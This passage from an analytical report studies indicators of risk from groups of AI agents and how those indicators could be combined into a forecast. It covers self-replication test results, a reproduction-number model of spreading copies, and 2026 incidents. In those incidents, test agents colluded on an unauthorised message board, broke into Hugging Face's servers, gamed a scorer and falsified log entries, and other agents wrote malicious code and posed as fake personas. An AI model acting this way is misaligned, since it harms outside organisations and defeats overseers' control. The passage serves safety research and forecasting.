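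Clean logs aren't evidence of collusion either. If they were taken as a sign of skilful hiding, no log could count against collusion. How seriously to take the possibility should depend on what the same models do in tests, though tests can miss things too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 0% to 90% with some guidance, and Nakamura and colleagues did not measure whether their models realised they were being tested. Agents may also make no effort to hide, as in the Hugging Face attack, where they coordinated on an unauthorised message board.

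An operator can estimate d, the chance that its monitors catch collusion, by planting pairs of agents with instructions to collude and counting how many pairs the monitors catch. If they catch 12 of 20, d is about 60% for that kind of collusion. It is probably lower for kinds the testers didn't think of.

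## How reliably can AI systems copy themselves?

In the studies of covert signalling, researchers decided how many agents took part, but an agent that can copy itself removes that limit. The number of groups, N in the estimate of expected incidents (N × q × p), would then no longer depend only on how many agents people launch. Shanghai AI Lab defines self-replication as an agent setting up a complete working replica of itself on other machines without human supervision. The replica includes the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its application code and the software it needs to run. Such copies would be hard to stop because shutting down one machine leaves the others running.

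Replication reliability is the share of attempts that produce a working copy. Published figures range from 0% to 90%, partly because models differ and partly because some tests leave much more of the work to the agent than others.

### The "red line" claim of 2024

In December 2024, Pan and colleagues at Fudan University announced that AI systems had passed the self-replicating "red line", a limit set in several international statements on AI safety. According to BGR's *AI can now replicate itself*, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B made a working copy of itself in five of ten trials, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B did so in nine of ten.

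BGR points out that the researchers had told the models to copy themselves and given them the tools to do it. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?* adds that the copies went only to a separate filesystem, and that the statistics had gaps. With ten trials, a 50% result is compatible with a true rate from 19% to 81%, and a 90% result with any rate above 56%. The test therefore can't establish which model was better.

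The experiment showed that fairly weak models could do the copying once they had access to the destination. It did not test whether they could get that access, the step where most real defences apply.

### Testing the parts separately

To spread over the internet, an agent has to obtain computing resources and model weights, get a copy running on a new machine, and keep it running when someone tries to remove it. RepliBench, which the UK AI Security Institute published in April 2025, tests these abilities with 20 families of tasks, such as passing the identity checks for a financial service. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families.

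That score is "pass@10", the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds on 7% of attempts reaches 50% on this measure. Pass@10 is a suitable measure for an attacker who can retry freely, but it greatly overstates reliability if the first failure raises an alarm.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives average success rates on 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 scored below 5%, and by summer 2025 two models scored above 60%. The leading models were good at obtaining money and compute, and worse at setting up a copy and keeping it running.

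The Institute nevertheless considered models unlikely to succeed in the real world, where they would have to complete several harder steps in sequence without detection. It had also seen no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. (The models that copied themselves in Shanghai AI Lab's overloaded service were doing an assigned job, which is a weaker sign of propensity than an attempt to escape.)

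To copy itself, an AI system has to succeed at every stage of a chain. If it succeeded 60% of the time at each of four stages, it would complete all four in only 13% of attempts. Failures compound in the same way in groups whose agents depend on one another. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, describes an experiment with an AI worm, a program that uses an AI model to spread from computer to computer. The agent found a weakness about 80% of the time, exploited it 53% of the time and then copied itself 88% of the time. It completed all three stages about 37% of the time, even with ready-made tools to help with the copying.

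Multiplying works there because each rate applies only to the attempts that got through the previous stage. Separate tests don't provide such rates. Every RepliBench task starts from a clean state the testers prepared, whereas an agent partway through a real attempt has to continue from whatever it did earlier, with less room left in its working memory. The product can also be too low, since an agent may be able to skip a stage. It doesn't need to steal weights that anyone can download, or to pay for a server it can break into.

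### Testing the whole chain

Air and colleagues, at the AI safety group Palisade Research, tested the full chain of steps. An agent on one machine had to break into another by exploiting a flaw deliberately left in a website, then set up a working copy of a model there. The table shows how far the agents got, excluding runs in which the model refused.

| Model | Took control of the machine | Copied the weights | Produced a working copy |
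|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 22% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 86% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 64% | 19% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 56% | 33% |

The three Claude models would have scored the same on a test of break-ins alone. Success at copying the weights improved first, rising from 22% with Opus 4 to 86% with Opus 4.5, while the final success rate was still low. One generation later, the final rate jumped to 81%. Success at the intermediate stages may therefore be a useful leading indicator, although one family of models is thin evidence.

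The final rate alone gave no such warning for OpenAI's models. GPT-5 failed in all 47 runs and GPT-5.1 in all 85. An assessor in November 2025 could have reported with 95% confidence that GPT-5.1 succeeded less than 3.5% of the time. Four months later, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 12 of 36 runs and refused to take part in another 46. Counting the refusals as failures lowers its success rate from 33% to 15%. Excluding them gives a better measure of capability, particularly for open-weight models, because anyone with the weights can train the refusals away.

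Some runs failed because the agents coordinated poorly. Qwen3.5-122B took control of the target in 64% of runs, but the second agent it was supposed to hand over to started in only half of those. Air and colleagues attribute most of the later failures to full working memory or slow transfers rather than a lack of ability, so better software around the same model could raise the success rate.

The Claude and GPT models can't access their own weights, so in these tests they installed Qwen3.5-122B instead. The 81% for Opus 4.6 therefore covers only the first step. Every later copy would depend on Qwen's abilities, so the figure doesn't measure how reliably a population could keep copying itself.

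Qwen3.5-122B copied itself, and some of its copies made copies of their own. The success rate was 19% for the original, 9% for first-generation copies and 6% for second-generation ones. If each generation had a single attempt, all three would succeed about once in 900 tries. Each generation faced a different target, so the decline doesn't necessarily mean that later copies are worse at copying themselves. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread to three more machines in 2 hours and 41 minutes before the researchers stopped it. Together with the original machine, these were on three continents.

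All the targets were easy to attack, since each had one simple flaw and none of the usual defences, and the instructions named the machine to attack. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly, who compared many of the test environments to "soft jelly" and noted that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for each new copy would be conspicuous. Air and colleagues expect the main obstacle to be finding machines that are reachable, vulnerable and powerful enough to run the model, but they didn't test this step.

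### Smaller models and cheaper machines

That obstacle would shrink if a capable model could run on ordinary household devices. Zhou and Freeman tested this for Anthropic in October (*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, 2026). A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, got an AI model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models of up to 30 billion parameters (a measure of size) could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them.

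The much larger GLM-5.2 did complete a simplified chain. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that it spread through all eight machines of a test network in four of five trials, and reached seven in the fifth. But GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters, ran on a separate server throughout and installed a far weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each machine. Like Opus 4.6, it wasn't copying itself. The researchers also left out the break-in, saying earlier work had covered it, according to the Russian-language article *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026) ("Anthropic warns").

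Zhou and Freeman project that small models will match GLM-5.2's performance on this chain by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. A self-copying population on household devices could follow soon after. Anyone with the same test can check the projection within months.

Such a population would run very slowly. Fifteen Android TV boxes running one model together produced 0.39 tokens per second, so 10,000 tokens would take them about seven hours. *Anthropic предупреждает* makes a comparison with Kimwolf, a network of more than two million hijacked devices. An AI population of that size would have the computing power of about 40 specialised AI chips. The number of copies is therefore a poor measure of what a population could do, though even a weak population might be hard to remove.

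### The reproduction number

Whether a population of copies grows depends on how many new copies each one makes before someone shuts it down. If a copy makes n attempts on average and each succeeds with probability p, the average number of new copies is:

R = n × p

Epidemiologists use R in the same way for infections and call it the reproduction number. With n = 10 and p = 5%, R is 0.5, so 100 copies produce 50, which produce 25, and so on until none are left. If p rises to 15%, R is 1.5, and 100 copies produce 150, which produce 225.

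A line that starts from one copy can still die out by bad luck when R is above 1. Let s be the chance that it grows lastingly. Each new copy starts a lasting line of its own with probability s, so the average number of new copies that do so is R × s. If the number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events, the chance that none of them does is e^(−R × s). Therefore:

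s = 1 − e^(−R × s)

For R = 1.5 this gives s = 58%. When R is 1 or less, the only solution is s = 0, so the line eventually dies out. If R is below 1, the line averages 1 / (1 − R) copies in total, including the first. The table shows how the outcome changes with p when n stays at 10.

| Success rate per attempt (p) | R | Average total before dying out | Chance of lasting growth |
|---|---|---|---|
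| 5% | 0.5 | 2 copies | 0% |
| 8% | 0.8 | 5 copies | 0% |
| 9.5% | 0.95 | 20 copies | 0% |
| 11% | 1.1 | – | 18% |
| 15% | 1.5 | – | 58% |
| 20% | 2 | – | 80% |

Replication reliability rises smoothly down the first column, but the outcome changes abruptly at 10%, without a jump in any ability. An assessor who saw the rate rise from 5% to 8% would have seen little harm at either level, yet another increase of three percentage points would push it past the threshold. The third column offers some warning, because lines that die out get longer as R approaches 1.

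The exact chance of lasting growth depends on the Poisson assumption. If every copy faces the same constant risk of shutdown instead, a few long-lived copies produce most of the offspring, and the chance at R = 1.5 falls to 33%. The threshold is R = 1 in both cases. Releasing several copies at once also reduces the role of luck. Under the Poisson assumption, starting with five independent copies raises the chance of lasting growth at R = 1.5 to 99%.

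How fast the population grows depends on the length of a generation as well as on R. At R = 1.5, going from one copy to a thousand takes about 17 generations. That is about 17 days if a generation lasts a day, and nearly six months if it lasts ten days.

### Why laboratory results don't give R

Qwen3.6-27B copied its own weights in 33% of runs. With ten attempts per copy, each copy would produce 3.3 new ones on average (R = 3.3), but only if every machine it targeted were undefended and able to run the model. If one machine in a hundred were suitable (an invented figure), the chance of success per attempt, p, would be 0.33% and R would be about 0.03.

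The number of attempts is just as uncertain. Air and colleagues report that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, and cite a median of 10 days before companies detect an intrusion. One attempt an hour for ten days gives an n of 240, and R is then 0.8 even with p at 0.33%. Doubling the share of suitable machines would raise R to 1.6. Laboratory tests therefore can't show whether R would be above or below 1 in a real release, because it depends mostly on quantities that nobody has measured.

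Copies can also help each other. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a worm in an isolated network. Its individual attacks often failed, but its copies kept returning to difficult targets until one succeeded. As with repeated attempts at a long task, retrying works only if the failures are partly due to chance. Otherwise, the extra attempts only give defenders more activity to notice.

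In another of Anthropic's experiments, each copy passed on notes about what had and hadn't worked. *Anthropic предупреждает* reports that Qwen3.5-9B's success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to 84% in later ones. If p rose by the same factor in a real population, a line of copies that started with R = 0.6 would reach 1.1, provided it survived long enough to learn. A test that starts every attempt from scratch would not measure this improvement.

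### What defenders can change

Defenders can lower p, the chance that each copying attempt succeeds, by fixing weaknesses. They can lower n, the number of attempts each copy makes, by finding copies sooner. If p is 15%, cutting n from ten to five lowers R, the average number of new copies each copy makes, from 1.5 to 0.75. The population then shrinks, although the agents are as capable as before. R also falls as suitable machines run out, even if defenders do nothing. If R starts at 1.5, growth stops once a third of those machines are no longer available.

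According to *Anthropic предупреждает*, isolating infected networks cleared 92% of the Mirai botnet, an earlier network of hijacked household devices, in 14 days. If the removal rate was constant, an infected device lasted about five and a half days on average. At that rate, a population of AI copies that would otherwise double every four days or more would shrink, and a faster one would keep growing. Zhou and Freeman expect a doubling time of "days", which could mean either outcome.

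The comparison with Mirai may be too hopeful. Mirai couldn't change its approach, whereas Anthropic's researchers expect AI botnets to adapt to defences. The clean-up also has no effect until internet providers act, and they must act together and quickly. But a change that closes a whole class of weaknesses, such as Britain's legal ban on default passwords, lowers p for every copy at once.

Researchers could estimate R better by releasing copies in an isolated network with ordinary defences and defenders who try to remove them, then counting how many new copies each one makes. The copies have to carry the same model as their parent and keep any notes they inherit. The test also has to be fairly large. If a hundred copies produced eighty new ones, the estimate of R would be 0.8, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to almost 1.

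## What have deployments and incidents in 2026 shown?

Figures for replication reliability, like those for most other indicators, come from tests in which researchers chose the agents, their tools and their surroundings. Such tests leave out much of what determines the risk in practice. Agents in everyday use, and tests that got out of control, can provide some of the missing evidence. In one 2026 case, hundreds of agents attacked an outside company without anyone telling them to.

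### How many agents run, and for how long?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, provides some of the most detailed public figures on exposure. The study measured how long Claude Code, the company's programming agent, works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile nearly doubled in about three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in January 2026, and then fell slightly.

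The increase was smooth across model releases, so better models probably weren't the only cause. Users also gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience, which means exposure can grow even when the models stay the same. New users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, which suggests that many were still watching it.

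Anthropic also sampled almost a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of them, and 0.8% looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. People were less involved in the most complex work, such as searching for unknown security flaws (67% of actions), than in the simplest (87%).

These figures provide little information about groups of agents, because Anthropic can't reliably link the requests it receives from other companies' software. It can't tell whether a thousand actions come from one agent or from a thousand, or whether those agents can communicate with one another. Anthropic later reported that coding agents were active in more than twice as large a share of GitHub projects as in late 2025, but this doesn't show how many agents are involved. There seems to be no public count of how many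 agents run at the same time across the industry, or how many of them share a service through which they could communicate.

Exposure inside an AI company can be much higher than these figures suggest. In July 2026, OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents in one set of tests, and many of them ran for days. OpenAI treated the exact number as confidential.

The number matters because one agent can open a channel that all the others then use. Suppose that one agent in 10,000 finds a way to contact the others (an invented figure). In a test with 100 agents, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 1%. With 20,000 agents it is:

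1 − 0.9999^20,000 = 86%

An assessor who ran the smaller test would almost certainly see nothing.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's July tests measured how well its models could attack software. The main one, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known security flaw. The agent must use the flaw to obtain secret data, called a flag, which proves the attack worked. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities, and it meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other.

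*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the agents' behaviour. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

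Some ExploitGym tasks are impossible because the flaw doesn't allow an attack. OpenAI's technical report on the incident says that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

On the evening of 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task found a place to post messages that other agents could read, and asked for help there. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. "We've found other agents!" one of them reasoned. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used this message board and sent over 70,000 messages and files.

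On 10 July an agent found working credentials for Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and shared them on the board. On 11 July agents broke into the company's servers, and about 700 joined the attack. They made up 58% of the agents that used the board in those days, but some of the others weren't active at the time. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon joined. OpenAI reports that agents ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

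Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including the attack's eleven most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably shut them down, but don't know why. The attack might have gone further if the coordinators had kept running. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. OpenAI didn't connect the attack to its own agents until 20 July, and by then agents had also gained administrator access to one of its research clusters.

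### How the agents worked together

The agent that started the board passed its notes to a new agent that had the same task and a much larger budget. The new agent organised hundreds of agents into several lines of work, and while it was active it sent about 10% of the assignments on the board. Agents often passed parts of their assignments on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that traced back to this coordinator. Other agents took over the coordination once the attack on Hugging Face was under way.

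The agents also invented rules as they worked. They named owners for shared files and could call for a hold or a veto on another agent's plan. When one owner and its file disappeared, a teammate announced a countdown, heard no objection and restored the file. The owner thanked it on returning. In another case, an agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a riskier plan and then went ahead. After a case of mistaken identity on 13 July, at least 19 agents published keys for signing their messages so others could check who sent them.

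Laboratory tests of teamwork would mostly miss this. Pairs of agents that work on one programming task for an hour don't need mailboxes, signatures or a handover to a successor. The agents here also made their own shared forum, which the developers had supplied in Anthropic's largest experiments.

It is less clear how much the group added to what its members could do alone. Wijk and colleagues think that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached some of the group's milestones. In a few cases this is almost true by definition, because the experiments required one agent to finish its run while others observed what happened afterwards. But single agents made the main technical breakthroughs in the attack on Hugging Face, building on what others had posted, and nobody has tested whether one agent with the same total compute could have done everything the group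 did. The strict form of a group threshold requires that comparison, so the incident doesn't settle whether the group crossed it.

### Agents that risked their own tasks

Much of the group's research depended on agents that were willing to fail their own task. The coordinator appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and asked them to try things that might crash their run. One agent agreed, announced what it would try and never reported back. Within ten minutes, other agents were warning everyone not to repeat the test.

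Some recruits hesitated. One that had promised to take part tried to delay by two hours, and another agent pressed it to keep its word, arguing that the result would "save hundreds". The hesitant recruit's last recorded reasoning favoured going ahead. Another recruit weighed the risk to its own task against the benefit to the others and withdrew minutes before the end.

This looks like altruism, and some agents used that word in their reasoning, but many volunteers believed they had already spoiled their own chances, so they had little to lose. "Our own utility maybe already near zero," one reasoned. Agents also shared discoveries that couldn't help with their own task, and Wijk and colleagues didn't notice any agents free-riding on the others' work. Self-interest may therefore not break up a group like this, although the studies in which language models overfished a shared lake gave reason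 to expect that it would.

### What were they after?

Within hours of the first message, the agents had found a general way to work out the flag for any task, so they didn't need Hugging Face to get their answers. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring software would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so they could have submitted the flags and passed.

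Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 89 were looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 showed an interest in helping other agents or strengthening the group. The main motive was the scorer for about 60 agents and solutions or earlier records for about 30. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels closely. The two motives may also overlap, since an agent may want old records because they show how the scorer works.

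OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) focuses more on agents looking up solutions online, though it also describes their preoccupation with the scorer. In both accounts, the agents were trying to pass a test, and neither account presents harm to Hugging Face as their aim.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to take part. One proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset but worried that the email might be manipulative, so it asked the other agents for consent, and they refused. Such concerns stopped some actions but rarely kept an agent from joining the attack. In an exchange quoted by OpenAI, one agent held off running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another posted "GO", which it took as permission.

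### How far can we trust the reconstruction?

Some of the limits come from the scope OpenAI requested. It covered 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. It excluded the agents' training, their later attack on OpenAI's own systems and the quality of OpenAI's response. OpenAI could also remove confidential details, although Wijk and colleagues say it withheld nothing else important to their conclusions, apart from omissions they note.

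Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, to read them. Sol made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. The investigators found no sign that it lied, but they aren't confident they would have noticed.

The investigators estimate that they had records of slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. All the falsified entries the investigators found were small, obvious tests aimed at the automated scorer, but more skilful falsification would have been harder to spot. The statements about motives are less certain than the number of agents and the sequence of events, which are probably reliable because they rest on message counts and two companies' records.

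### What OpenAI had seen before July

OpenAI's technical report lists earlier events that now look like warnings. The table shows the time between each event and the first break-in at Hugging Face, on 11 July.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days before the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file | 60 |
| About 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission, and an internal team notices this and the use of a message board | 46 |
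| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to an internal service | 15 |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff trace it to the agents but let the test continue | 14 |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff discover the administrator access and take the service offline | 6 |
| 8 July | A day after the tests resume, agents set up new message boards | 3 |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) draws attention to the alert of 27 June. The observation in late May may matter more, because it left over six weeks to act. OpenAI took the affected service offline on 5 July, the same day that staff understood the problem, so the delay was mostly in recognising what the signals meant. The people leading the July response didn't know how significant the agents' messages were, although colleagues had seen such messages in May.

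The response also addressed the particular weakness but did not change the agents' tendencies. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the old board. The first agents in the investigators' data started on the evening of 7 July, and within about 20 hours some of them were communicating again by a different route. A few hours later, another agent started the main board without knowing about the first one. Agents reinvented the idea independently and quickly, so it probably wasn't a rare accident.

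OpenAI later searched the records of a training run that had contributed to its internal model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed roughly flat, but more serious kinds, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply, as had attempts to probe the surrounding systems. OpenAI believes the communication began as a side effect of training agents to collaborate with an official tool. In August 2025, Epoch AI predicted that developers would start training models to coordinate, which in retrospect was a useful clue.

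### Running the indicators back

The table shows, in hindsight, which indicators had moved by the end of June. It includes some results that became public only later.

| Indicator | What it mainly measures | Evidence on models available by the end of June | Had it moved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination scores | Capability | Kim and colleagues' teams did no better than single agents on average; Mythos 5's jump in pooling facts became public in August | Not in public |
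| Task length | Capability | The best models had reached the limit of METR's tasks | Yes |
| Cheating in tests | Propensity | METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way | Yes |
| Covert signalling | Capability and propensity | In Nakamura and colleagues' audit, a private channel had no detectable effect on agents' actions | No |
| Self-replication | Capability | Claude Opus 4.6 took over weakly defended machines in 97% of runs | Yes |
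| Number of connected agents | Exposure | OpenAI had not published a figure | Unknown to outsiders |
| Near misses | Propensity | OpenAI had seen agents exchange unauthorised messages, reach the internet and scan its internal network | Yes, but only inside OpenAI |

The capability indicators that had moved could not be used to predict when an attack would happen. Models had been able to break into weakly defended machines for months, and a long time horizon makes a multi-day attack possible without making it likely. The group grew because OpenAI launched more agents that then found the board, not through self-replication.

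The research on covert signalling was misleading. Researchers had given agents a private channel and hadn't measured how often agents with an impossible task would create one themselves. Skill at hiding messages also mattered less than expected, because nobody checked the board for several days.

METR's finding on cheating was probably the best public warning, since the attack grew out of attempts to cheat. But the finding concerned Sol, which powered only about 5% of the agents, and outsiders had no measurements of the internal model that powered the rest. How likely agents are to compromise systems also depends heavily on the setup. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that agents were over 100 times less likely to do so during ExploitGym when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get. A hundredfold increase in the number of agents with similar access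 would roughly cancel that reduction.

Even people who study these risks for a living had the wrong picture. Cotra has listed five points on which the investigation surprised her, although she already knew that the attack had happened. She had expected a few agents, not over a thousand. She had thought that reports of agents leaving notes might be garbled, that the agents wanted the answer keys, and that they would have made no sophisticated effort to cover up misbehaviour. The agents' willingness to sacrifice their own tasks was the remaining surprise. Most of these points concern propensity or exposure, which the published indicators covered worst. (She also expects agents to be capable of keeping a hidden operation running inside an AI company within about six months.)

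A single incident can't show how good an indicator is. Some signals came before this attack, but we don't know how often similar signals appeared without an attack following. If OpenAI's staff dealt with dozens of alerts like the one on 27 June, their decision to let the test run looks more understandable, and the alert carried less information than the table suggests. OpenAI's claim that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in also calls for caution, because the company improved its monitors' ability to detect this type of behaviour after studying the incident. A fair test would use an incident that the monitors' designers haven't seen.

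### Unsanctioned actions in a British test

A smaller incident became public two weeks after OpenAI's. From 25 to 28 July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran agents on cybersecurity challenges with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* says that agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that agents went beyond the test in 10 of 122 runs, which involved seven models, and took 19 unsanctioned actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

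In the most serious case, an agent wrote malicious code and invented online identities to get a person to accept it, according to The Next Web's *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*. The person rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed. Cyber Daily reports that AISI began investigating within an hour of noticing the activity.

AISI concedes that its design choices partly enabled this behaviour, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. Out-Law reports that AISI hadn't explicitly told the agents what they must not do on the internet. But OpenAI said the prompt prohibited the internet access involved in its model's two actions, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*. If both statements are right,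 the instructions must have restricted some kinds of access without covering what agents did once online.

Ten runs out of 122 is 8%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4% to 15%. The rate probably differs widely between models. If AISI divided the runs evenly, each model had about 17. Sol's two actions can account for at most two of the ten runs, so Mythos 5 accounts for at least eight, or about half of its runs. The other five models would have a rate of zero, though with only 17 runs each, a true rate of up to 16% would still be compatible with that result at the 95% level.

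The test is much better evidence than the Hugging Face incident in one respect, because AISI published the number of runs as well as the number of incidents. It shows how often an agent oversteps its task, but gives little evidence of what many agents would do together.

### Are incident rates a leading indicator?

Counts of serious harm come too late to serve as a warning. Near misses, such as an unauthorised message or a failed attack, are more useful because they are more common and usually come first. Suppose there is one harmful incident for every 50 near misses. If near misses rise from 20 a month to 40, the increase is unlikely to be chance. The expected number of harmful incidents rises only from 0.4 to 0.8, with a 45% chance of none in the second month, so an assessor who counted only harms could easily miss the change.

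Forecasting harms from a count of near misses works only if the ratio between the two stays about the same. It can fail in cases like OpenAI's training data, where unauthorised communication became more serious while its overall rate hardly changed. A count therefore needs to separate levels of severity. For groups of agents, the four levels could be an attempted message to another agent, a working channel, joint action outside the task, and access to someone else's systems. The notes of May were at the second level and the events of late June at the third, so such a record would have shown the agents moving up the levels before they reached Hugging Face.

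Some measures are also too coarse to serve as warnings. The Next Web mentions an earlier AISI finding that every frontier model AISI had tested for cheating did cheat. That share can't rise any further, so only a change in how often models cheat per run could still serve as a warning.

The bigger difficulty is that the number of reported incidents depends on who is looking and who tells the public:

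reported incidents = actual incidents × share detected × share disclosed

Public reports of incidents can rise even as incidents become less common. Suppose 20 incidents occur in one quarter, and companies detect 30% of them and disclose half of those, so the public hears of three. In the next quarter 15 occur, but after a scandal companies detect 60% and disclose two-thirds of those, so the public hears of six. Something like this may have happened in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI searched its old records far more thoroughly than before. A run of disclosures in the following months is therefore weak evidence that agents suddenly became worse.

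Incident counts can also be too low. OpenAI's agents were in Hugging Face's systems for about two days, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. If the target had been a small company with no security team, the incident might never have been counted. Companies also have reasons to keep quiet. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they considered whether their report would discourage other developers from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of their wording and redactions.

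An assessor can correct for some of this. The most important step is to publish a measure of use, such as agent-hours, alongside incident counts, so that readers can distinguish a rise in incidents from a rise in use. An assessor can also plant known cases, such as pairs of agents instructed to collude, to estimate the share that monitors detect. When a company changes its monitors, it can run the old and new versions side by side for a few weeks to see how much of any increase in recorded incidents comes from better detection. OpenAI has the transcripts to do this for its own agents. A developer in Anthropic's position would need a way to tell which requests belong together before it could do this for agents that other companies build on its models.

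## How can the indicators be combined into a dated forecast?

Coordination scores, time horizons and incident counts each describe one part of the risk, but a developer deciding when new safeguards must be ready needs a probability and a date. Forecasters can get these by fitting a statistical trend to past results and extending it, or by asking people who follow the field. Researchers have tried both methods on single models, and the errors in those forecasts give some idea of how far off a forecast for groups could be.

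### Extending a trend in general ability

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, predict benchmark scores in two steps. A straight line gives the general ability of the best models at a given date, and an S-shaped curve converts that ability into a success rate on a particular benchmark:

ability = a + b × (release date)

success rate = 1 / (1 + exp(−(c + d × ability)))

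They fit the line only to models that led the field when they came out, but they fit the curve to all models because they expect ability and score to be related in the same way for weak and strong models. Including all models gives them more data for the curve, since few models ever lead the field.

They tried two measures of ability. One is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, where users compare two models' answers and pick the better one. The other is the first principal component of many benchmark scores, the weighted combination that captures the most variation between models. In earlier work by Ruan and colleagues, this component accounted for about 80% of the variation in benchmark scores.

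Pimpale and colleagues back-tested the equations on 38 models, fitting them to the earlier releases and predicting the best later scores on six benchmarks. The typical error (root mean square) was 8.2 percentage points with the principal component and 9.5 with Elo, compared with 12.5 when they predicted scores directly from the date. But some of the test periods lasted only two months, so the back-test is weak evidence about forecasts a year ahead.

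They then used Elo, which is available for nearly all public models, to forecast three agent benchmarks for January 2026. SWE-bench Verified consists of real software bugs, Cybench of tasks from hacking competitions, and RE-Bench of machine-learning problems on which human experts score 1. The table compares the forecasts with the results Epoch AI collected. The last column roughly converts each error into time, based on when the same forecast would have reached the actual score.

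| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026 | Best result by the end of 2025 | Timing of actual progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 80.9% | Up to 3 months late |
| Cybench | 66% | 82% | About 6 months early |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.13 | About 17 months early |

The RE-Bench comparison is a little unfair, because the result covers only five of the seven tasks and the forecast relied on tests with little elicitation (effort to draw out a model's best performance). Pimpale and colleagues also warned that their method might be too conservative, since it ignored models that improve by reasoning longer before they answer. Their 95% interval for reaching a score of 1 on RE-Bench ran from August 2025 to May 2033. The actual date falls inside it, but an interval of almost eight years is too wide for planning safeguards.

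Elicitation alone moved the forecasts by almost two years. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the researchers' simple agent software and 62% with the best public software. The researchers expected the best-elicited agents to reach 90% in March 2026 and lightly elicited agents to do so in January 2028. An assessor who forecasts danger from tests of lightly elicited agents will therefore tend to set the date too late.

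The first step would also work for groups of agents, because it uses only the ability of individual models. The second step needs scores for groups on the same task across several generations of models, and hardly any exist. Even with them, the curve could fail to predict a sudden jump like the one Mythos 5 made in pooling private facts. The method also forecasts only capability, not how often agents will attempt something harmful or how many of them will be able to reach one another.

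### Asking forecasters

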